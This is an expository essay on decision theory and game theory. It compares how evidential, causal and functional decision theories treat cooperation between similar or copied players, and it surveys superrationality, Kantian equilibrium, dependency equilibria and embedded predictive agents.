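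The Traveler's Dilemma also has a range of σ with no equilibrium. Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. If not, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. At σ = .45, undercutting any shared price above $2 by a dollar gains ten cents on average. From $5, it yields .55 × $6 + .45 × $4 = $5.10. But when both sellers charge $2, raising the price to $5 yields .45 × $5 = $2.25 on average, so that is not an equilibrium either. The range without an equilibrium runs from σ = .4 to σ = .5. Both sellers charge $2 below that range, and both must charge $5 once σ exceeds two thirds. The lack of an equilibrium is a weakness in a theory meant to predict behaviour, but it does not affect the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues prove that every symmetric game with two players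 and two acts has a similarity equilibrium at every σ.

### More than two players

Adding players can make cooperation harder or easier to justify, depending on what happens to the total benefit. In the public-goods game that Kundu and colleagues analyse, each player can put one unit into a pool, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. Each contribution always produces 1.5 units in total, but the contributor's share of that shrinks as the group grows. The threshold for σ therefore rises from one third with two players to one half with three and .63 with ten, and it approaches two thirds in very large groups.

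Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's letter to twenty people so that each cooperator gives $2 to every other participant, while each defector keeps $5. The total benefit of cooperating therefore grows with the group. Under EDT, a participant whose choice has the same Δ with all nineteen others should cooperate if 19 × $2 × Δ exceeds $5, or when Δ is above about .13. With only three others, Δ would have to be above about .83. Many weak correlations can therefore favour cooperation as much as one strong correlation. Oesterheld's extreme case is a billion distant agents, each 1 per cent more likely to cooperate if the player does, so she can expect ten million more cooperators if she cooperates.

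Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much similar players can lose by failing to coordinate. If σ is the same for every pair among n players, the gap between an equilibrium payoff and the best payoff they could get by all acting alike is at most 1 − σ^(n−1) of the range between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. Here σ^(n−1) is the chance that all the others switch when one player does. At σ = .9, the loss is at most 10 per cent of the range with two players, 19 per cent with three and 61 per cent with ten. These figures are the worst case over all symmetric games. In the public-goods game just described, players with σ = .9 all contribute, whatever their number, and lose nothing.

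### Why CDT has no threshold

A causal decision theorist replaces x and y with a single probability that is the same for both of her acts, so the difference is always zero and cooperating is worth c less than defecting, however similar the players are. Kundu and colleagues accept that she will reject their equilibrium for this reason, and leave open whether an ideally rational player would use it.

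Neal defends the causal answer by comparing how well cooperators and defectors do. If players from one population pair off at random, the cooperators in Lewis's game end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors. Cooperators can do better on average only if the population contains groups with different rates of cooperation and players tend to meet members of their own group. Suppose two equally large groups play the small game, each only among its own members, and 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other cooperate.

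| | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly cooperative group** | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| **Mostly uncooperative group** | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Both groups together** | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Δ is .64 for a player who does not know her group, so EDT tells her to cooperate. But defectors in each group score a full point more than cooperators, and she cannot choose her group. Neal thinks any remaining sense that she ought to cooperate is a moral feeling, which is irrelevant because the players are stipulated to be completely selfish. A follower of EDT will answer that she too would defect if she knew her group, since Δ would then be zero. The theories disagree only while her own decision is evidence about which group she is in.

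### Why FDT asks a different question

A follower of FDT would want to know why the members of each group choose alike. If they all work through the problem by the same procedure, its output determines both her choice and her partner's. If a shared temperament inclines them towards one act without being part of their reasoning, the correlation is what Yudkowsky and Soares call merely statistical, and she disregards it however strong it is. She could therefore defect in the small game with a Δ of .64, where a follower of EDT would cooperate.

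*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats similarity as all or nothing. An FDT player cooperates only with a player that shares its decision function, so it cooperates with another FDT player but not with a CDT player. Two FDT players each receive 7, compared with 4 each for two CDT players.

A player may be unsure whether the other is running the same procedure as she is. Suppose she gives this a probability m, and thinks that otherwise the other's choice has no connection with hers. Cooperating is then better when m exceeds c/b. The calculation is the same as for Δ, but m leaves out correlation from any other source. Errors weaken the connection without ending it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one calculator's answer is still a good guide to another's even though a cosmic ray might have disturbed either one. If a copy carries out the procedure's output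 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, an output of "cooperate" rather than "defect" raises the chance that it cooperates from .1 to .9, which is more than enough to make cooperating better in both games.

Near copies are harder to classify than faulty ones. Two calculators with different designs can compute the same sum, so players can run the same procedure through different mechanisms. The shared function is clear for addition, but not for two people who weigh mostly the same considerations in slightly different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares lack a general method for identifying the shared function, and that gap matters most for near copies.

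## What happens to the correlation when copies differ or have had different experiences?

The thresholds for cooperation assume a given value of Δ, but two copies may differ from the start, and they will differ more if they then have different experiences. Some differences barely change Δ while others eliminate it, and a small difference can reduce Δ more than a large one.

### Where copies come apart

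The overall similarity of two players is only a rough sign of how similarly they will make this decision. A faulty copying process can change how the second player decides, but many faults would not affect this choice. Oesterheld imagines near copies, one of whom has forgotten a childhood memory while the other is better at basketball. He expects them to choose alike almost every time, because their reasoning about the game does not depend on these things. A fault that reversed only the last step of that reasoning would make the two always choose differently, so Δ would be −1. Two programs that share only the routine they use for this decision can have a Δ of 1.

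Suppose each player's reasoning ends in a 70 per cent probability of cooperating, and each then uses her own random device to pick an act. If a player knows this probability, Δ is zero, as it is with strangers whose rate of cooperation she knows. But the players' probabilities still match exactly. When both players of the small game cooperate with probability r, each expects 1 + r points, so a follower of EDT who is choosing the probability itself should set it to 100 per cent.

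Different inputs and memories affect the correlation only if they give one player a reason that the other lacks. According to Oesterheld, acting for a reason gives a player no evidence about agents who don't have that reason. If one copy defects because a partner cheated her after the copies were made, her defection is little evidence of what a copy who never met that partner will do.

Players who reason the same way can make opposite choices if their stakes differ. Suppose one player loses 1 point by cooperating and the other loses 1.9, and each gives the other 2 points by doing so. Then c/b is .5 for the first player and .95 for the second. If both believe that Δ is .7 and compare it with c/b, the first cooperates and the second defects. Once the first player foresees this, she has no reason to cooperate either. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Kollin (2022) mentions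 the remedy of choosing one policy for both roles before considering which role one has. The policy "cooperate in either role" leaves both players better off than joint defection, but a player has to stick to it after she learns her role.

Having a different name from the other players does not help a player who wants to exempt herself from cooperating. In Oesterheld's example, Dennis would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to exempt Dana, so both end up defecting.

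### How quickly differences add up

A simple model illustrates how small differences combine. Two copies start with the same verdict, which is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". Each then departs from it with probability e, independently of the other. If a player cooperates, the other cooperates too when both kept to the verdict or both departed from it, so x = (1 − e)² + e². If she defects, the other cooperates only when exactly one of them departed, so y = 2e(1 − e). Subtracting gives:

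Δ = (1 − 2e)²

| Chance that each copy departs (e) | Δ | Small game | Lewis's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .81 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| .10 | .64 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| .20 | .36 | Defect | Cooperate |
| .40 | .04 | Defect | Cooperate |
| .49 | .0004 | Defect | Defect |

EDT recommends cooperating only if e is below about .146 in the small game and about .484 in Lewis's. If two copies each stick to the shared verdict 80 per cent of the time (e = .2), they are too unreliable for EDT to recommend cooperation in the small game.

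The model can also represent copies that have had different experiences. Suppose each new experience has a 1 per cent chance of flipping a copy's verdict. After n experiences each, Δ is .98 to the power 2n. Cooperation remains the better choice for up to 17 experiences each in the small game and up to 170 in Lewis's. The threshold for Δ is five hundred times lower in Lewis's game, but this allows only ten times as many experiences because Δ shrinks by a constant proportion with each one.

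These figures depend on other assumptions besides the 1 per cent rate. If each experience instead had a 1 per cent chance of turning a copy into a permanent defector, cooperation in the small game would survive 40 experiences. The starting odds also matter. If e is .1 but the shared verdict had only a 5 per cent chance of being "cooperate", about two thirds of the players who cooperate are departing from a shared verdict to defect. Cooperating is then weaker evidence about the copy, and Δ is .25 instead of .64. The rate at which real copies drift apart would have to be measured.

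### Two approximations of one theory

EDT responds to these differences gradually, because cooperation under EDT requires only a large enough Δ. Kollin argues that FDT does not, and that two realistic followers of FDT would defect against each other. Real agents have too little computing power to carry out the ideal theory in full, so they have to sample possible outcomes or rely on rules of thumb, and two agents will probably do so in slightly different ways. They are then running different procedures. When one agent considers changing the output of her own procedure, the other's output stays the same, so defecting is better for her whatever the other does. Under an evidential version of the theory, she instead considers what her output indicates about the other's. Since both procedures aim at the same ideal, each is evidence about the other, and close approximators can still cooperate.

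In the illustrative model, FDT's recommendation depends on which step a player treats as hers to set. In the small game with e = .2, if she imagines setting the verdict that both players share, each expects 1.8 points from "cooperate" and 1.2 from "defect", so she cooperates. If she imagines setting only what her own procedure finally returns, she expects one more point from defecting, so she defects. A follower of EDT also defects here, since Δ is .36. FDT could therefore be either more or less cooperative than EDT with the same near copy. One reader replied to Kollin that logical facts enter such models for practical reasons, so different agents may represent them differently. That weakens the claim that FDT *must* defect, but leaves a follower of FDT without a rule for choosing between the two answers.

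The simplest repair Kollin considers is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. He replies that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and that the slightest difference breaks the connection. But a large number of possibilities does not make a match improbable. Two installations of one program may well use the same approximation, and in Lewis's game a chance of just over one in a thousand is enough. Kollin's reply is more convincing for agents designed by different people.

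Both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. Kollin objects that, to follow the same procedure, they would have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in exactly the same place. He identifies a procedure with a complete table listing an act for every situation, so changing a single entry makes it a different procedure. But it is hard to see why a player facing one particular game should care about the entries for other situations.

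Agents might also independently settle on an obvious way to approximate the theory. Kollin thinks this method would have to be implausibly precise, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up accuracy to use it. Sharing a method would also strengthen the correlation that EDT relies on. He is more open to cooperation if one agent's procedure is derived from the other's, because one agent's output then affects the other's. For a similar reason, an FDT agent may still take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor models the agent's own approximation.

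The last proposed fix is for each agent to reason as if she were running the ideal theory that the other's theory approximates. Each would then seem to partly control the other. According to Kollin, this fails when both agents do it. Each imagines that she alone is the ideal reasoner, that her opponent wrongly imagines himself to be one, and that he will cooperate whatever she does. Each therefore defects to exploit the other.

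If two developers start their systems from different basic principles, the correlation may be too weak for any theory to recommend cooperation, so even evidential reasoners can fail to cooperate. Kollin also assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, and he thinks no neutral test can show which theory performs better. A causal decision theorist can accept his whole analysis of FDT without seeing a problem in the result.

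### What a player must believe about the other

A player can expect her counterpart to match her cooperation only if she has some confidence that he gives weight to correlations when choosing, forms beliefs much as she does, and has evidence that supports the same conclusions as hers. She must also accept that a correlation is a reason to act, which followers of causal decision theory (CDT) do not.

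Sharing a decision theory is therefore not enough to ensure cooperation. One follower of EDT may have read that the two players reason alike, while the other has read that they do not. The second will defect, and the first should too if she realises what he believes.

How the players reached their beliefs may matter, because it helps to show whether their choices would still have matched if Alice had chosen differently. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow EDT and conclude, by quite different routes, that their choices are linked. That shared belief is enough to make both cooperate, but it does not make the belief true. If Bob is instead a simple program that always cooperates, Alice gives up a point for nothing by cooperating, because he would have cooperated anyway.

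### Does knowing one's own inclination remove the evidence?

Even a strong correlation between two players may not help a player who knows herself well. Oesterheld discusses an example from Yudkowsky in which a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also inclines people to chew gum, although gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8 per cent of chewers and 11 per cent of non-chewers die. EDT seems to recommend not chewing, because chewing is evidence of the gene.

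The usual reply, known as the tickle defence, is that the gene works by producing a noticeable desire for gum, which philosophers call a "tickle". Once a person notices the tickle, she already has evidence that she carries the gene, and chewing gives her no further evidence. The tickle is said to screen off the gene from the act. EDT then recommends chewing gum, as CDT does.

Ellery Eells extended this defence to Newcomb's problem. He assumed that any common cause of a rational person's act and the predictor's forecast has to work through her beliefs and desires (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). If she knows these, her act gives her no further evidence about the million, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Jeffrey applied a similar idea to the prisoner's dilemma. He said that by the end of deliberation, a prisoner who knows her own decision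 knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting.

The defence succeeds in the illustrative model. Once a player has worked out that the shared verdict is "cooperate", she knows that her copy will cooperate with probability 1 − e. Her own choice to follow or depart from the verdict gives her no further evidence about the copy, so Δ is zero and defecting gains her a point. With an exact copy the defence fails, because the copy would make any last-moment departure too, as in Jeffrey's ratifiability test. Self-knowledge therefore threatens cooperation only if it comes before the player has finished deciding and the copies can still diverge after forming the inclination she observes. If the copies share the reasoning that she is still carrying out, she has no settled inclination to observe yet.

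The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected that a player may not learn enough about herself in time to change her decision. In his account of deliberation, which Huttegger sets out, a player grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. As she approaches certainty, her act becomes weaker evidence. With e = .1 in the small game, Δ exceeds one half only while she puts her own chance of cooperating between about 24 and 76 per cent. If she starts at 50, her confidence that she will cooperate rises to 76, where the two acts look equally good, and she stays undecided. If she starts below 24, she ends up certain that the verdict is to defect. Skyrms found the same pattern in Newcomb's problem, so the defence does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT.

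Huttegger answers that a player has no reason to stop reflecting just because two acts look equally good, since she may learn more about herself as long as her act is still evidence. If further reflection keeps weakening the evidence, the dominant act eventually looks better, and in his models of Newcomb's problem she ends up taking both boxes. This result depends on reflection continuing to remove the correlation. He accepts that it might not, for example if a predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. Lewis had already objected that the tickle defence covers only fully rational agents who know their own minds, and that partly rational agents also need advice.

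Copies are a good example of the exception, because copying reproduces influences a player cannot detect as well as those she can. A quirk that affects both decisions can keep them correlated even after each player has examined her own motives, if neither knows about the quirk. The models of deliberation assume an answer to how much of the correlation would remain, but this is an empirical question about self-knowledge.

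### When it pays to learn more

A player who is unsure how similar she is to the other player may be able to find out before she chooses. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks when a follower of EDT would pay to find out, assuming that neither player can predict or observe the other's choice. In his symmetrical case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so cooperation requires a Δ above one third. For a small fee, each can press a button that reveals whether Δ is .5 or .1.

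If Alice thinks the two answers are equally likely, Δ averages .3, so without the button she should keep her dollar. If she presses it and pays only when the answer is .5, she expects to gain 50 cents half the time, so the information is worth 25 cents to her. This assumes that Bob's decision to use the button is correlated with hers in the same way.

The advice is stranger when the correlations run in only one direction. Finnveden puts Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, with a Δ of .5 each time and zero in the other direction. This could happen if each had already learned something about one neighbour's choice. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice should send money to Carol, because this is evidence that Bob will correspondingly send money to Alice. Sending it to Bob would be evidence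 only that Bob will send money to Carol.

Suppose each Δ of .5 reflects even odds between a perfect link and none, and a player can pay 10 cents to learn which it is. Without checking, Alice expects to gain 50 cents by paying Carol. If she checks her own link to Bob and pays Carol only when it is real, she expects to gain only 15 cents, because Bob will likewise check his link to Carol and may then refuse to pay Alice. If she instead checks *Carol's* link to her, her expected gain rises to 90 cents. Bob likewise checks Alice's link to him, so he pays her exactly when her choice is evidence about his. Finnveden derives this from stipulated probabilities and says he still finds the conclusion puzzling.

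Other information can do harm. Oesterheld describes a postal worker who can predict the answers in a game like Hofstadter's almost perfectly. He tells each of the twenty players how many of the others will defect, and tells most of them that 18 of the 19 others will. A player who believes him learns almost nothing more about the others from her own choice, so under EDT she defects, as do the others. If he had told everyone that all the others would cooperate, each would still have done better by defecting. They would all benefit from committing to cooperate before they hear the prediction. Finnveden's buttons are harmless by comparison because they leave the average Δ unchanged and only show when Δ is higher or lower.

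Commitment could also preserve cooperation when copies later have different experiences. Finnveden argues that a follower of EDT who can design her own successor would want it to help those whose choices are correlated with *hers*, rather than with the successor's. Two copies who wake up identical could therefore each bind themselves to cooperate next year. Each would take her own commitment as evidence of the other's, and it would not matter how much they had diverged by then. Under CDT, the original would have to commit before being copied.

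### Does the correlation extend beyond close copies?

Oesterheld doubts that a player is correlated only with near copies of herself. He argues that agents with very different minds and goals can follow the same decision theory and may share the reasoning that bears on cooperation. The correlation extends only to those who take such reasoning seriously. If a player knows that the nineteen others in Hofstadter's game all make fun of it, her cooperation is no evidence that they will cooperate.

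Some agents might even tend to do the opposite of what she does, in which case cooperating would make things worse. Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general pattern, because learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperated should normally raise one's estimate of how many others do. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. Among n players who are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, the average Δ between pairs can be as high as 1 but no lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.1 for eleven players.

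These arguments give some reason to expect a positive Δ between agents who think about cooperation in similar ways, but they do not show how large it is. Oesterheld expects strong correlations between people on Earth to be rare, and notes that people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He therefore applies his argument mainly to very large numbers of distant agents.

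## Which equilibrium concepts make cooperation between like reasoners stable?

Whether an outcome is stable depends on what a player expects to happen if she departs from it. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by changing her act alone. Joint cooperation in the small game is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to defection gets 3 instead of 2. Other equilibrium concepts let the second player's act change along with hers. In the similarity equilibrium of Kundu and colleagues, for example, he makes the same change with a fixed probability. Each of these other concepts needs an account of why he would change too and what counts as the same change.

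### Superrationality

Hofstadter defined superrational thinkers recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. Such a player assumes that the others will reach the same answer to the same problem, so she considers only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. In the small game, these are joint cooperation, which pays her 2, and joint defection, which pays her 1, so she cooperates. She makes this assumption only about superrational partners and defects against anyone else.

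The definition refers to itself, so a player can use it only if she already believes the others are superrational. Hofstadter accepted this. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he calls the argument "simply a statement of faith that reasoning is universal", at least among rational thinkers, and denies that it involves any mystical causality. A Nash analysis of the small game also ends with both players making the same choice, but Hofstadter imposes this as a constraint before the players compare their options.

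Superrational players can choose the same probability of cooperating instead of the same act. Suppose we raise T in the small game from 3 to 5. If each player independently cooperates with probability r, each expects 1 + 3r − 2r² points. This is highest when r is three quarters, which gives each player an expected 2.125 points, compared with 2 if both always cooperate. Superrational players randomise whenever the average of T and S exceeds R. In the original small game that average is 1.5, so they always cooperate.

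Randomising is essential when the players need to act differently. In Hofstadter's (1983) *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, a trillionaire named Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send him a telegram at his expense, but they may not communicate. If exactly one sends a telegram, that person receives a billion dollars, and otherwise nobody receives anything.

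If all twenty send a telegram, or if none does, they get nothing. They do better if each sends one with the same probability, s. Any of the twenty could be the lone sender while the other nineteen stay silent, so the probability of exactly one telegram is 20 × s × (1 − s)^19. This is highest when 1 − s = 19s, so s is one twentieth. Someone then wins about 38 per cent of the time. Each player has a 1.9 per cent chance of the prize, worth about $19 million on average.

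This solution is not a Nash equilibrium. If the other nineteen each send a telegram with probability one twentieth, a player who sends one for certain raises her chance of winning from 1.9 to 38 per cent, at no cost. If all twenty reason this way, they all send telegrams and nobody wins.

### When copies need to differ

The Platonia solution works only if the players randomize independently. Twenty exact copies that used the same random numbers would all send telegrams or all stay silent.

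Two simpler games show the difficulty. Two exact copies each say "heads" or "tails". In the first game, each gets a point if their answers match, and in the second, each gets a point if they differ. Swapping the names of one player's options turns either game into the other, so classical game theory treats them as the same game. Yet the copies always win the first. They win the second only half the time if they toss separate coins, and never if their coins always match.

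Talking alone does not help, because each copy would send the same message it receives. Talking works well if each copy also has its own coin. If each tosses its coin ten times and they compare results, the two sequences have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being identical. When they differ, the copies can agree that the one whose sequence comes first in some fixed order will say "heads". Different numbers on their doors would also be enough, though the copies' inputs would then differ.

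Players with different options or payoffs may have no common act to choose. Fourny (2017) contrasts superrationality with Nash's assumption that players choose independently, and has extended superrationality to unequal players with a procedure that eliminates outcomes. The procedure starts from the highest payoff each player can guarantee herself. It keeps only the outcomes that are at least as good as this for everyone and better for someone, then repeats the step with those that remain. In the small game, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Only joint cooperation improves on this without making either player worse off, so only joint cooperation remains. In some games the procedure eliminates every outcome and gives no answer.

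### Roemer's Kantian optimisation

In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, the economist John Roemer (2015) defines a *simple Kantian equilibrium*, in which each player takes the act that she would most like everyone to take. The name refers to Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. In a symmetric game, all players agree on the best common act. The calculation is the same as Hofstadter's, so Kantians cooperate in the small game, and do so three quarters of the time if T is 5.

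One of Roemer's main examples is a lake where each person's fishing leaves less for the others. Suppose two people fish there for a total of H hours. Each catches 15 − H fish an hour and values an hour of her time at three fish. If both fish for h hours, each one's gain, her catch minus the value of her time, is h × (12 − 2h) fish. This is highest at three hours, when each gains 18. In the Nash equilibrium, both fish for four hours and gain only 16, because the fourth hour raises each one's catch only from 27 fish to 28. But if both are fishing for three hours, either could raise her own gain to 20.25 by staying for four and a half, which would reduce the other's to 13.5.

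When people differ, they may not want everyone to work the same number of hours. Roemer therefore gives two more general versions. In a *multiplicative* Kantian equilibrium, nobody would want to multiply everyone's effort by the same factor. A fisher tempted to fish 10 per cent longer asks whether she would like everyone to fish 10 per cent longer. Three hours each passes this test, but so does two hours for one fisher and four for the other, with gains of 12 and 24. In this example the test determines the total hours but not how the fishers divide them.

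In an *additive* Kantian equilibrium, nobody would want everyone to raise or lower their effort by the same amount. Roemer applies this version to hunters who share their catch equally. Suppose an hour of hunting brings in four kilos of meat, and an hour of rest is worth three kilos to a hunter. With two hunters, each gets only two kilos from an hour of her own work, so she would rather rest. But if both rested for that hour, each would lose four kilos of meat and gain rest worth only three, so a Kantian keeps hunting.

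In the small game, we can treat a player's probability of cooperating as her effort. Joint cooperation then passes all three tests. Joint defection fails the simple and additive tests, because each player would like both to become more cooperative. It passes the multiplicative test only because zero times any factor is still zero.

### Belief, morality or behaviour?

Roemer's players have ordinary selfish preferences. He distinguishes cooperation from altruism, noting that two people may build a house together simply because each wants to live in it. He changes only how the players optimise. Elsewhere, he writes that Nash optimisers view the other players as part of the environment, while Kantian optimisers view them as part of the action.

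Kantian equilibrium is not a theory of rational belief, because a Kantian fisher does not think that the others will stay out longer if she does, and she needs no evidence that their choices are correlated with hers. If Δ is zero, EDT recommends defecting in the small game, but a simple Kantian still cooperates. Against an exact copy, the Kantian and evidential questions have the same answer, because the copy will do whatever the player does.

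Kantian optimisation is mainly a hypothesis about behaviour, but Roemer suggests that it also expresses a sense of fairness, and that groups whose members learned to reason this way prospered. He uses it to explain why people recycle when each person's contribution is negligible and nobody punishes those who don't. He also argues that it explains why people punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. If every punishment depends on the threat of a later one, selfish Nash players won't carry out the last, so the earlier punishments and the cooperation they support also fail.

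Roemer also cites an experiment in which 34 pairs of students played a trust game once. The first player could send money to the second, who received a multiple of it and could return any amount. Eleven first players sent everything, as a Kantian would. Of their eleven partners, three split the total equally, which is the Kantian response, and nine returned at least as much as the first player had started with. Kantian reasoning could explain some of these choices, but so could gratitude or a taste for fairness. Roemer claims only that he cannot reject the hypothesis that many people are Kantian optimisers.

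Roemer also denies that such people are irrational. He asks why rationality should forbid cooperating if it would make everyone better off. A follower of CDT can answer that a player in the small game still gives up a point she could have taken without changing anyone else's choice. Roemer describes another way of choosing but does not show that this answer is mistaken.

### Unequal players and Nash opponents

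Sher objected in 2020 that Kantian reasoning requires a measure of effort, and that different measures can lead to different outcomes. Renaming or rescaling the players' strategies leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged but can change its Kantian equilibria. Roemer accepted the point and replied that cooperators have to identify the relevant symmetry in their situation, so the choice of measure is part of the moral content of the model.

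*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. In its example, two countries benefit from the total reduction in emissions, but each pays for its own reductions, and country 1 can make them more cheaply.

| What the countries imagine changing | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own reductions (Nash) | 1.50 | 1.80 |
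| Everyone's reductions, by the same factor | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Everyone's spending, by the same factor | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Both countries do better in either Kantian outcome than in the Nash outcome. But country 1 does better if they compare reductions and country 2 does better if they compare spending, and each could sincerely say that its preferred measure requires everyone to do their part. In his reply, Roemer explains why they need a shared standard, but not which one to adopt. Grillo (2026) looks instead at how players divide their gains over the uncooperative outcome, which guarantees that everyone benefits from cooperating.

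The problem largely disappears for copies. Sloev and Lianos show that when identical players make equal efforts, changing the measure in the same way for all of them does not affect the equilibrium condition. The heads-and-tails games are a problem even for copies because only one player's options are renamed.

Kantians can also do worse than the Nash players they meet. Suppose each unit a player contributes to a common project gives both players one point, and a player who contributes x units loses x²/2 points. Two Nash players contribute 1 unit each and get 1.5 points each. Two Kantians contribute 2 units each and get 2 points each. If a multiplicative Kantian meets a Nash player, she contributes about 1.62 units to his 1, and she gets 1.31 points while he gets 2.12.

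Roemer answers that many people are *conditional* Kantians, who reason in this way when they trust enough others to do the same. A few people who cooperate regardless, whom he calls saints, can then determine whether the rest cooperate. Suppose that in a village of ten, one person always cooperates, a second cooperates once one other person does, a third once two others do, and so on. All ten will end up cooperating. If the first person also waits for somebody else to start, nobody will cooperate.

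*Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* compares Kantian and Nash players in an evolutionary model, and finds that Kantians have an advantage as long as they can identify which kind of player they face. If they cannot, selection favours Nash players.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, offer a different defence, in which Kantians apply the multiplicative test only to contributions above the Nash level. In the example, that level is 1 unit. A Nash player contributes nothing above it, and multiplying zero gives zero, so the Kantian can no longer imagine him contributing more when she does. She also contributes 1 unit, and each gets 1.5. Two Kantians still get 2 each. The Kantian applies the same test to everybody, but she still has to know which kind of partner she has met, because she contributes 2 units with a Kantian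 and 1 with a Nash player.

### Dependency equilibria

A follower of EDT cooperates with a copy because of what she believes about it, so she needs an equilibrium concept that includes those beliefs. Spohn introduced one in 2003, the *dependency equilibrium*, to rationalise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (Portakal and Windisch, 2024, *Dependency equilibria*). It is a probability distribution over combinations of acts, in which the players' acts may be correlated. Each act that a player might perform must have the highest expected payoff available to that player, where the expected payoff of an act is conditional on performing it. A player therefore considers what the other is likely to do given her own act, whereas in a Nash equilibrium she holds the other's strategy fixed.

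The following probabilities form a dependency equilibrium in the small game.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| **She defects** | 12.5% | 37.5% |

If she cooperates, he cooperates with probability .75, and she expects 1.5 points. If she defects, he cooperates with probability .25, and she also expects 1.5. The same is true for him, so neither has a better option. Their Δ is .5, the threshold at which EDT is indifferent in this game. Any overall rate of cooperation is compatible with a Δ of .5, so there are dependency equilibria in which the players average anything from 1 to 2 points.

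If both players always cooperate, the probability of what one does when the other defects is undefined. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) therefore follows Spohn in treating such an equilibrium as the limit of cases in which every combination of acts has some probability. For example, the players might almost always cooperate together and occasionally defect together, with mismatches rarer still. As the exceptions become rarer, the expected payoff stays close to 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because the players' choices may be independent. An outcome in which one player always exploits the other is not, because the exploited player gets 0 and could expect at least 1 by defecting.

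Other games also have many dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, while its dependency equilibria come from a set with many dimensions. Spohn's concept therefore shows which beliefs would make cooperation stable, but not which beliefs the players should have.

For exact copies, the setup determines the players' beliefs, and joint cooperation is the only equilibrium. For other players, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes Spohn as treating their earlier causal interactions as a common cause of both players' acts. This explains how a correlation could arise, but its strength depends on the particulars of the case.

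Correlation alone does not make cooperation stable. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a device privately recommends an act to each player, and a player who considers ignoring her recommendation assumes that the others will still follow theirs. In the small game, she gains a point by defecting whatever the device has recommended to the other player, so joint defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In a dependency equilibrium, as *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) explains, players compare payoffs conditional on their own acts, so their expectations about the other player may change with the act they consider.

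The *evidential equilibria* that Al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed in 2015 also describe players who follow EDT. If each player of the small game thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to match her, both cooperate. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami wanted a more accurate description of how people choose, while Spohn argued that choosing in this way is rational.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, try to explain where such beliefs could come from by modelling agents that learn. An ordinary learning agent has beliefs about its surroundings but treats its own choices as separate from them. An *embedded* agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's own way of behaving as well as the other agents'. It therefore predicts its own actions and also learns from them.

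If such an agent thinks it may be playing against a copy, cooperating makes it more confident that it is in a universe where its copy cooperates. This correlation comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, because in any single universe neither player's current move depends on the other's. The agent then chooses as EDT recommends. Meulemans and colleagues adopted EDT partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible, so the resulting cooperation is not independent evidence for EDT.

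In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. For example, each player in a prisoner's dilemma might believe that the other will cooperate if and only if it does. Both then cooperate, as each expected. Since neither defects, neither finds out whether the other would have defected too.

In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents know how the others behave and use the same probabilities to predict the result of an act that nobody performs. If these probabilities cover only universes in which the players are copies, defecting would give a player a payoff of 1 instead of 2, so joint cooperation is stable. If they hold the other player's cooperation fixed, defecting would give a payoff of 3, so joint cooperation is unstable. Some authors call equilibria of this second kind "objective", but Meulemans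 and colleagues prefer "common knowledge" because the players still have to assume something about acts that nobody performs.

Their main convergence result concerns agents that play the same game repeatedly and see each other's moves. After enough rounds, the agents will very probably be choosing what is best given beliefs that are close to the truth, so their play will be approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all started with the same beliefs, their play will also be close to an embedded equilibrium. The result requires every agent to assign some probability to every possible history, including histories in which it does things it never will. Each agent's beliefs must also contain a *grain of truth*, which means that the agent assigned the actual universe a positive probability, however small, from the start.

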